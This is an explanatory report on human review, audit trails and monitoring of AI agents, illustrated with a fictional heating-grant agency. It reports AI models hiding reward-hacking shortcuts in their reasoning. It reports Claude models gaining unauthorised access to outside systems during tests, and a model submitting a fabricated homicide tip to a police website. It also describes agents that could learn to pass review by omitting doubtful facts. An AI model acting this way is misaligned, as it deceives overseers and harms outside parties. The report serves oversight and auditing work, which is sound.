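None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations can't begin until the Parliament adopts its own, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In mid-November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned.

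The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act leaves "meaningful" fairly open, though ministers can make regulations about it. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data such as health records. Data protection law would probably allow a British heating agency's AI agent to refuse most applicants on its own, but not those whose medical notes it had used.

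### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Even diligent reviewers can develop automation bias. If 95% of an agent's refusals are correct, a reviewer who looks for a mistake usually finds none and learns that looking is rarely worth the time. The agent's draft also anchors her. Once she has read that a household earns 14,200 euros, she tends to look for confirmation of that figure and may not ask whether anyone's income is missing.

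Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly.

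Reviewers can fail to oversee a tool by ignoring it as well as by always following it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score, which did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

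The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt where the AI was better.

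A reviewer improves on an AI's decisions only if she can tell when to overrule it. Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since. If the pattern still holds, a better AI makes her job harder, because its errors are rarer and more of her corrections are mistakes.

### Experiments with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whichever AI made them. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but not bias by nationality. The centre concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent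 discrimination and may even perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

These professionals followed the machine's recommendations 55% of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping them, but they disagreed no more often when the recommendations were discriminatory. Reviewers can miss discrimination because it is usually a pattern across many decisions, and a single biased recommendation can look reasonable. The heating agency should therefore look for discrimination by comparing refusal rates between groups, rather than expect reviewers who see one file at a time to notice it.

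Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Their 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, four of the candidates had equal credentials, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. With no advice or neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at about the same rate. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. Because these candidates were equally qualified, participants had little reason to disagree with the AI, so the experiment probably overstates how often recruiters would follow its advice to reject a clearly better candidate.

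Evidence from recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scores the gender fairness of the candidates who reach a recruiter's attention (higher is fairer). The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score was 0.791 when recruiters chose among those recommendations and 0.813 when they searched by hand. Searching by hand after looking at the recommendations may have been the fairest.

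The recruiters' role probably explains much of this. They could choose among many candidates and then look for others, so they kept doing their own job. A reviewer at the heating agency gets one finished draft to approve or reject.

Reviewers' knowledge of the tool's weaknesses may also matter. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole judgements alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of how fair that advice was. The explanations made the joint decisions fairer. By contrast, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

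These results are compatible if knowing where a tool goes wrong helps more than knowing how it works. The heating agency could note on the relevant files that the agent often miscounts adult children who are away at college. That would probably help a reviewer more than a fluent account of the agent's reasoning, which may just make a wrong draft more convincing.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

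Reviewers may also get worse with time. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how an operator gets less practice as a machine takes over routine work, and is then least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. The pilots of Air France flight 447 were in roughly that position.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them, so its overseer relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. As she does less of the underlying work, she becomes less able to see when a summary is wrong.

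They add that training could make this worse. Suppose the heating agent's provider counts each signed draft as a success and adjusts the agent to earn more signatures. Leaving a doubtful income figure out of a draft avoids questions and gets the draft signed. Over time the agent could become better at passing review without becoming better at deciding grants, though nobody intended this. The agency can reduce the risk by forbidding the provider to use sign-off rates as a measure of quality.

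The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and on early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that reviewers catch fewer errors after a year in the job.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced a system that highlights possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. When these doctors did use AI, they still handled the instrument themselves. Reviewers who only read an agent's drafts get less practice than that, so their skills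 may well fade faster.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They partly accept the objection that better explanations and tools would solve the problem, but point out that a tired reviewer won't read a better explanation either. They also reject the view that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such systems and existing rules require oversight now.

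The first objection has some merit, because losing a skill matters only if someone still needs it. A reviewer can forget how to add up payslips by hand without harming anyone, but she still needs to know what counts as a household under the grant rules and which documents are often misleading.

The obvious remedy is regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend along with breaks and rotation between tasks. Each of the agency's reviewers could decide four files a day from scratch, spending 15 minutes on each. This would take one of her six hours of daily review time and leave about 3.1 minutes for each of the other 96 files, down from 3.6.

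### Does a human signature make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't carry out the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies do harm by letting governments justify tools they otherwise couldn't defend.

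This could happen at the heating agency. A charity points out that one in twenty of the agent's refusals is wrong. The agency replies that the agent only makes suggestions and that a trained official makes every decision. The charity can't easily show that the officials miss most of the errors, so the agency puts the agent into service.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review that case through a democratic process before the agency adopted the tool.

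One could object that Green's standard is too strict. People with AI outperformed people alone in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, so an agency might make fewer mistakes than before, even with weak review. If so, the improvement would come largely from the tool, and the agency should defend its agent by comparing error rates with those of its old clerks rather than by citing a reviewer's signature.

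Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. *Better together*, an article on oversight in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An official may notice a hardship that the rule-makers didn't foresee, and an applicant may reasonably want a person to consider her case. This is a good argument for human review, but it depends on the official having time to consider the case.

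The Parliament Magazine's article is more practical and proposes making tests of oversight compulsory. It notes that oversight sometimes works, as when child welfare staff corrected wrong algorithmic advice. The proposal is close to Green's own demand for evidence and is probably the best answer to him. He is right that a signature proves very little. But if the heating agency dismissed its reviewers, all 20 daily errors would reach applicants. It makes more sense to find out how many errors the reviewers catch and then decide whether the agent should go on drafting refusals.

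### Testing whether review works

Many organisations would start with the override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect, but can be very misleading. With 20 wrong refusals among 400, four teams of reviewers could produce these results:

| How the team reviews | Override rate | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
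| Catches every error | 5% | 20 | 0 |
| Overturns one file in 20 at random | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| Catches one error in five and signs the rest | 1% | 4 | 0 |
| Overturns 45% of files, right or wrong | 45% | 9 | 171 |

The first two teams have the same override rate, although one corrects 20 times as many errors as the other. The last team appears independent but can't tell a good draft from a bad one. If a manager sets a target override rate of 5%, tired reviewers can meet it by overturning a few files at random.

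Changes in the disagreement rate are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers disagree less as a shift goes on or as cases get harder, which would point to fatigue. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

A very short review time is good evidence of a poor review, since a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a file with six documents can't have read them. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. The agency should check whether review time rises with the complexity of the file. If reviewers spend 3.6 minutes on both a pensioner living alone and a family with three incomes, the queue probably determines how long they spend on each case.

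A better test is to have reviewers judge some files before they see the agent's draft. This prevents anchoring and records their independent judgment. It takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

The agency can use each reviewer's four practice files a day to estimate how often its agent wrongly refuses people, which it can't learn from its accounts or from complaints. Across the team, the files come to 16 a day, or 400 in 25 working days. If the agency picks them at random from the refusals, it can expect about 20 of the 400 to be wrong. When a reviewer disagrees with the agent, a second official would have to decide which is right, because the reviewer may be mistaken.

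To find out how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work, the agency needs cases where it already knows the answer. It can place known mistakes among the real cases. These are called seeded errors, or canaries in Mitchell and colleagues' term. Good ones come from real mistakes, such as past refusals that the agency later had to correct, with the names and dates changed. They should include easy errors, like an income that doesn't match the tax register, and hard ones, like a lodger whom the agent counted as a family member. If all the seeded errors are easy, the agency will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

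The agency should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not which files are fake. It should use so few fake files that errors stay about as rare as in ordinary work. The software must also stop any signed test file before a letter goes out.

Testing reviewers without telling them which cases are real is a kind of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Ten files per reviewer are also too few for the agency to rank its reviewers, because someone who catches 2 of 10 seeded errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

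### Forty planted errors at the heating agency

Suppose the agency plants 40 errors over ten working days, one per reviewer per day, and the team catches 8. The catch rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 35%. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers correct about 4 of the 20 wrongful refusals each day and sign off on the other 16, with a range of 13 to 18 based on the interval. At an average of 200 euros per refusal, each day's 16 missed errors cost households 3,200 euros.

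Even the favourable end of that range is poor, so the agency can act without a bigger sample, but it would need one to show that a new arrangement works well. With 40 seeded errors, the team would have to catch at least 37 for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

Retraining the reviewers is unlikely to be enough while they have only 3.6 minutes per file. An automatic comparison with the tax register can remove some errors before a reviewer opens the file, but it doesn't help in the lodger's case.

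The agency could have its reviewers read fewer files more carefully. In 24 hours of review time, they can spend 15 minutes on each of 96 refusals. If they chose those files at random and caught 80% of the errors in them, they would correct 3.8 errors a day, about the same as now. If software ranked the files by risk and put 12 of the 20 errors among the 96, they would correct 9.6 a day at the same catch rate.

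With the ranking, reviewers would catch more than twice as many errors, but the other 304 applicants would get a refusal that no person had read. Article 22 would almost certainly prohibit this unless a law authorised automated refusals. The present arrangement, in which someone glances at every file, corrects fewer errors but at least looks lawful. To review every file properly and comply with the law, the agency would need 17 reviewers. With only four, it would have to hold each proposed refusal until someone had time to read it, which would add 304 files to the backlog every day and leave those applicants waiting for heating money.

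## Keeping an audit trail that others can check

A household that the heating agency refuses in January may not challenge the decision until April. By then the reviewer who signed it has handled thousands of other files, and the provider may have replaced the language model. To explain the decision properly, the agency needs an audit trail, which records, as events happen, what the tool did, on whose authority and with what result.

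The trail should show any reader what happened, who authorised it, which rule applied and how it ended. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, lists nearly the same questions for a business dispute, and warns that many companies would have only a chat log and the agent's own summary to show. He thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but that companies need a proper record once an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. That threshold suits companies, but a public agency should use a different one, because the heating agent's grant refusals most need a record even though refusing a grant spends no money.

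### A record of one refusal

Suppose the agent drafts a refusal for file 5108. The applicant's adult son is away at college and, under the grant rules, still counts as part of her household. The agent misses this and applies the lower income limit for someone living alone. The trail could contain the following:

| Field | Content for file 5108 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Task 5108-1, a number that every program involved records |
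| Time | 14 January: draft at 09:41, review from 11:20 to 11:23, letter at 12:05 |
| Authority | Grant agent 3, acting for official 217, with permission to read documents and draft refusals |
| Versions | The exact version of the language model, of the agent's instructions and of the proxy's rules |
| Rule | Grant rules of 1 October: income limit of 14,000 euros for one person |
| Data consulted | A payslip, a pension letter, a rental contract and a college letter; the applicant's tax register entry as it stood at 09:40 |
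| Denied actions | The agent asked for the son's tax register entry, and the proxy blocked the request because he isn't an applicant |
| Agent's output | Refuse: household of one, income 14,900 euros |
| Reviewer's change | Reviewer 2 opened two of the four documents, corrected the income to 14,200 euros and signed the refusal |
| Result | The case system sent a refusal letter; no payment |

The blocked request is probably the most useful line. It shows that the agent had come across the son, although its draft treats his mother as living alone. A log of only successful actions would have left this out. Neely gives a simpler example from a product demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could make refunds of less than $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the model stopped a $40 one. Neely thinks systems should be built with a limit outside the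 model and a record that shows the limit worked.

The reviewer's line is also unusual. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, observes that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from how people and AI work together, for example from unclear roles or the way someone carried out oversight. At the heating agency, an ordinary log would show that a person had approved the refusal. The fuller log shows that she spent three minutes on it, fixed a minor error and left two documents unopened, including the college letter.

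The agency has to save the agent's output because it may not be able to reproduce it later. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may write a different draft from the same documents. The tax register also changes, so the trail needs the figures as they were that morning. If the agency recorded only "consulted tax register", an auditor in April might find a corrected income there and wrongly conclude that the agent had misread the register.

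### The legal minimum

The AI Act requires much less detail than this. *Article 12* (European Commission), its rule on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Notes that staff compiled after a complaint would therefore not be enough.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the same rule, lists the three purposes the logs must serve. They must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after the sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The list doesn't include helping an affected person challenge a decision, though logs that serve the listed purposes will often help with that too.

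Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a system that decides on benefits, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

Article 19 then requires the provider to keep the logs, as Article 26(6) does the deployer. Each must keep only the logs it controls, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws can change that period, and the European Commission's copy of Article 26 mentions data protection law in particular.

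The six-month minimum is short for the log of a benefits decision. If the agency refused file 5108 on 14 January, it could delete the log in mid-July, perhaps before a court had heard the case. The applicant could argue that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" has to cover the time for an appeal, and that seems the better reading. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so a court might get a full description of how the agent was supposed to work but no record of what it did.

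Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these duties don't apply yet, and the technical standards that should fill in the details aren't finished. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, sent a draft standard on logging to their members for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on choosing which events to log, on storage and retention, and on protecting logs and privacy, and it includes a warning that the text may change without notice. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems generally. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft.

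The European standard may be published without the usual formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a delayed AI standard can skip this vote if the consultation on it is positive. The standards bodies would then deal with the comments in the next version, so a weakness that someone points out now could remain in the first one.

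The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard gains special legal status only after the Commission checks that it reflects the Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until a standard is listed, providers have to interpret Article 12 for themselves.

### Making later changes detectable

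After a complaint, an administrator at the agency could change "two of the four documents" in the log to "all four documents". A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such a change, though it doesn't prevent it.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Unlike the HMAC codes in macaroons, a plain hash needs no secret key, so anyone who has the text can check the hash.

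In a hash chain, the software adds each entry's hash to the next entry before hashing that one. With H as the hash function:

- *h*₁ = H(entry 1)
- *h*₂ = H(entry 2, *h*₁)
- *h*₃ = H(entry 3, *h*₂)

If the administrator alters entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 2. She can update entry 2 to match, but that changes entry 2's own hash, so she also has to update entry 3 and every entry after it. Deleting an entry from the middle of the log causes the same mismatch. A genuine correction, such as the reviewer's new income figure, has to go into a new entry that refers to the old one.

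The chain does little by itself, because someone who changes an entry can use a computer to recalculate a million later hashes in seconds. The agency therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside, for example by sending it to the national audit office every evening. The audit office stores 64 characters a day and can't learn anything about the applicants from them. If it later recalculates the chain and gets a different hash for 14 January, somebody has changed the log for that day or an earlier one. The administrator could still rewrite entries made since the previous evening, so an agency worried about this could send a hash every hour.

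A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. If each of the 1,000 daily applications produces 20 entries, the log grows by 20,000 a day. An auditor checking the day's first entry against that evening's hash would have to work through all the others.

A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, makes this much easier. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, called the root, is left, and the agency sends the root to the audit office. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of eight entries, the agency gives the auditor the entry and three hashes:

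1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and gets *h*₃.
2. She joins it with *h*₄ from the agency and calculates *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄).
3. She joins that with *h*₁₂, the hash for entries 1 and 2, and gets the hash for entries 1 to 4.
4. She joins that with the hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the result with the root at the audit office.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the agency sent the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The heating agency would reach a million entries after 50 working days. Its auditor or the applicant's lawyer could check the refusal in file 5108 without opening anyone else's file.

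The method is well tested. Public logs of the certificates that identify websites have used Merkle trees since 2013.

### What the hashes can't prove

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed an entry since the agency sent the root, but not that the entry was true. The trail for file 5108 would pass every check even though its household size is wrong. If the case system counts a document as opened when a reviewer only scrolls past its title, the hash of that false entry will still match.

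The log may also be incomplete. Numbering the entries reveals later deletions, but not actions that no program recorded. To find unrecorded actions, the agency has to compare the log with records that other people keep. Every grant on the bank's list of payments should have an entry, and so should every refusal letter on the printing company's invoice. The day's 1,000 applications should all appear in the log as approved, refused or still open.

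The agency can reduce both problems by having the proxy and the case system write the log, since they carry out or block the agent's actions. The agent should have no permission to edit the log. The proxy should also log each action before forwarding it, and stop the agent if logging fails. A fault in the logging software would then delay some grants, but without this rule the agent could keep acting with no record.

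### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The least reliable part of the trail is the agent's explanation of its own behaviour. If somebody asks the agent in April why it refused file 5108 in January, the language model writes a plausible answer from whatever text it receives. It has no memory of the decision, and it may not be the same model that made it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can omit what influenced the answer, though it seems like better evidence because it dates from the decision itself. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models a hint about the answer to a question. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but more recent evidence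 suggests that training can make the problem worse.

That evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completed tasks, and a model can learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work properly. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

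Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. Google also examined a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

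The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the 36.4% isn't an estimate for commercial agents. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to find problems, but not a good way to rule them out. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

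The agency should still save the agent's reasoning, since a wrong assumption about the household may appear only there. But it should label the reasoning in the trail as the agent's own account and keep it separate from what the proxy recorded. If the agent wrote, for file 5108, that it found no sign of other household members, its blocked request for the son's tax entry contradicts that.

The agency could also ask its provider whether the agent's training rewards reasoning that looks good. If the provider says yes, the agency would have reason to rely on the reasoning even less.

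### Where trails usually break

The trail for file 5108 is tidy because a single proxy handles every action. In practice, an agent's actions often leave traces in several systems run by different companies, and an investigator has to piece those traces together.

One common problem is shared credentials, which make the agent's actions look like the official's unless the agency uses tokens that name both.

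Another problem is the lack of a common identifier. Suppose the main agent has a second agent read the college letter, and the second agent uses a third to translate it. Each keeps its own log with its own numbering. Matching the entries by time may not work, because the housing department uses the same document reader, which may receive several requests in the same second. The remedy is to create one task number at the start and send it with every request. An existing web standard, Trace Context, does this by passing a 32-character identifier from one program to the next.

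The number links the steps but doesn't record who was entitled to order them. Ibrahim and Li point out that the acting party changes from one step to the next, so the system also has to record who delegated what to whom. They consider it impractical to prevent all misuse by agents that find and use new tools as they work, so they rely more on detection and on an accurate record of each authorisation.

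Common software doesn't necessarily provide such a record. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to databases and other software. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP's July 2026 release lets organisations decide centrally which agents may use which systems, but that the protocol still has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. An organisation may therefore control an agent's access well but be unable to establish afterwards what the agent did with it. Until MCP includes such standards, a deployer can send all MCP traffic through its own proxy and log it there.

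Sometimes a good log exists, but only the provider has it. If the provider runs the heating agent on its own servers, the agency may see little more than a summary screen. Article 26(6) doesn't help much, because it covers only logs under the agency's control. After a serious error, the agency would have to ask the provider for evidence that might show the provider was at fault.

The agency's contract should therefore require the provider to deliver a full copy of the log every day, in a format that agency staff can read without the provider's software. If the audit office also gets the hash each evening, the agency and the provider can each prove it if the other later rewrites its copy.

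### Privacy and retention

An audit trail detailed enough to explain the refusal in file 5108 contains payslips, pension letters and details of family circumstances. Over six months, or about 125 working days, the agency would collect such records on 125,000 applications, along with a minute-by-minute account of how its four reviewers work. A thief, a curious clerk or an overzealous manager could misuse these records.

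The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act allows for this by making its six-month minimum subject to data protection law. But deleting records early can hurt the people whose privacy it protects. If the agency deletes the college letter in July, the applicant loses evidence that could have shown in September that the refusal was wrong.

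Some choices make the conflict smaller. The trail can refer to a document in the case file and store its hash instead of a second copy. The hash lets an auditor confirm that the letter in the file is the one the agent read. For an applicant who qualifies on health grounds, the trail can record that a document confirmed this and leave out the diagnosis. The agency can also give different parts of the trail different readers and different lifetimes:

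| Part of the trail | Who may read it | When the agency deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, income and household data | Staff on the case; auditors who record a reason | After the time for an appeal and any court case, but not before six months |
| The agent's reasoning | The same people | At the same time |
| Reviewers' times and changes | Auditors, and managers only as figures for the whole team | At the same time |
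| Versions, rules and decisions, without names or file numbers | Auditors and researchers | After several years |

Personal data is hard to delete from a hash chain because removing an entry looks like tampering. The usual solution is to keep the data in a separate database and put only a hash of it in the chain. The agency can then delete the data but leave the hash, so the chain still passes its checks.

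A plain hash doesn't protect an applicant's income well enough, because a computer can hash every whole number up to 100,000 in less than a second and find the one that matches. The software should therefore add a long random text to the data before hashing it, and delete that text along with the data. The remaining hash is then practically useless for finding out the income, but an auditor can tell only that a record existed, not what it contained, so the agency should suspend deletion for any file under complaint.

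Collecting less data can also hide discrimination. The agency can't discover that its agent refuses older applicants more often unless it knows applicants' ages, information the plaintiffs in the Workday case lack. The agency could calculate refusal rates by age, sex and nationality each month while it still has the files, then keep only the totals. It has to choose the groups before it deletes the files, because it can't check any others afterward.

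## Checking the trail, stopping the agent and undoing harm

The heating agency's audit trail grows by 20,000 entries a day, and a mistake recorded in it can't be corrected until someone finds it. Appeals will reveal some mistakes, but many refused applicants believe the letter and don't appeal, so the agency has to search the trail for mistakes itself.

### How many files to check

The reviewers correct about 4 of the agent's 400 proposed refusals a day, so 396 letters go out. Of those, 16 (about 4%) are wrong. If an auditor picks one refusal at random, she has a 96% chance of picking a correct one. If she picks *n* refusals, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.96ⁿ. For 74 refusals, that is 4.9%, so she has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

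That assumes she recognises an error when she sees it. An auditor who spots 80% of errors needs 93 files for the same chance, and one who spots only 20%, like the agency's hurried reviewers, needs 373. Reading 74 files properly is therefore better than skimming several hundred. At 15 minutes each, the 74 files take 18.5 hours, about three days' work for one person.

The agency already knows that its agent makes some errors, and estimating how many takes a bigger sample than finding one. An auditor who finds 3 errors in 74 files can conclude only that the true error rate is between about 1% and 11%. With 16 errors in 400 files, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 6%. One auditor could read 400 files in a month by reading 20 each working day, which takes five hours.

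The department that made the decisions shouldn't choose the files. A good arrangement is for the national audit office to draw the file numbers after receiving the evening's hash, so that the department can't alter the log entries for those files unnoticed.

### What alerts find and what they miss

An alert goes off only for events that someone anticipated. The agency has alerts for reaching the spending cap and for unusually few approvals, but neither would go off if the agent miscounted the households of college students. A random sample can reveal that mistake even if nobody suspected it.

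However, sampling is nearly useless for finding rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts. The scan found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

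Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as severe. If each case was in a single transcript, someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 254 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the cases.

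An alert can also stop an action before it happens, which an audit can't do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The heating agency needs alerts like this for disasters it can identify in advance, such as an email containing a diagnosis. It also needs random checks for everyday errors.

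### Who should do the checking

An internal auditor can open any file and knows why the grant rules changed in October. But her budget or promotion may depend on people who would prefer good news. An outside firm has less to fear from the head of grants, though it wants the agency to hire it again. A national audit office is more independent than either, but it may see only what the agency hands over.

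Preparing for an outside review can expose problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic discovered its missing transcripts while assembling files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

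The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit under it wouldn't have produced the evidence on age that the Workday plaintiffs need.

Lucas Wright and colleagues searched for published results at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so one that expects an embarrassing audit has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

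Enforcement was weak as well. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors probably looked harder or knew better what to look for.

The heating agency could have an internal auditor read the 20 files a day and let the audit office recheck some of them and check others of its own choosing. The audit office should have the right to see the full log and publish its findings. New York's experience suggests that the agency also shouldn't decide whether the audit applies to it, and that a bad result should require it to act by a fixed date.

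### A false tip about a murder

An incident in Philadelphia shows how long an agent's mistake can go unnoticed, even at a company with very good access to its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police collect tips about open homicide cases. On 18 July the model filled in and submitted the site's tip form.

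The model made up the tip, which read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the fields for a name and contact details empty.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), although Landymore says 8 October. The police then found the tip in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

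The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Going by the date CBS News gave, the delay was closer to three months, at 81 days. Slow detection was the larger failure, because Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, and telling the police as soon as it found out would have saved only nine.

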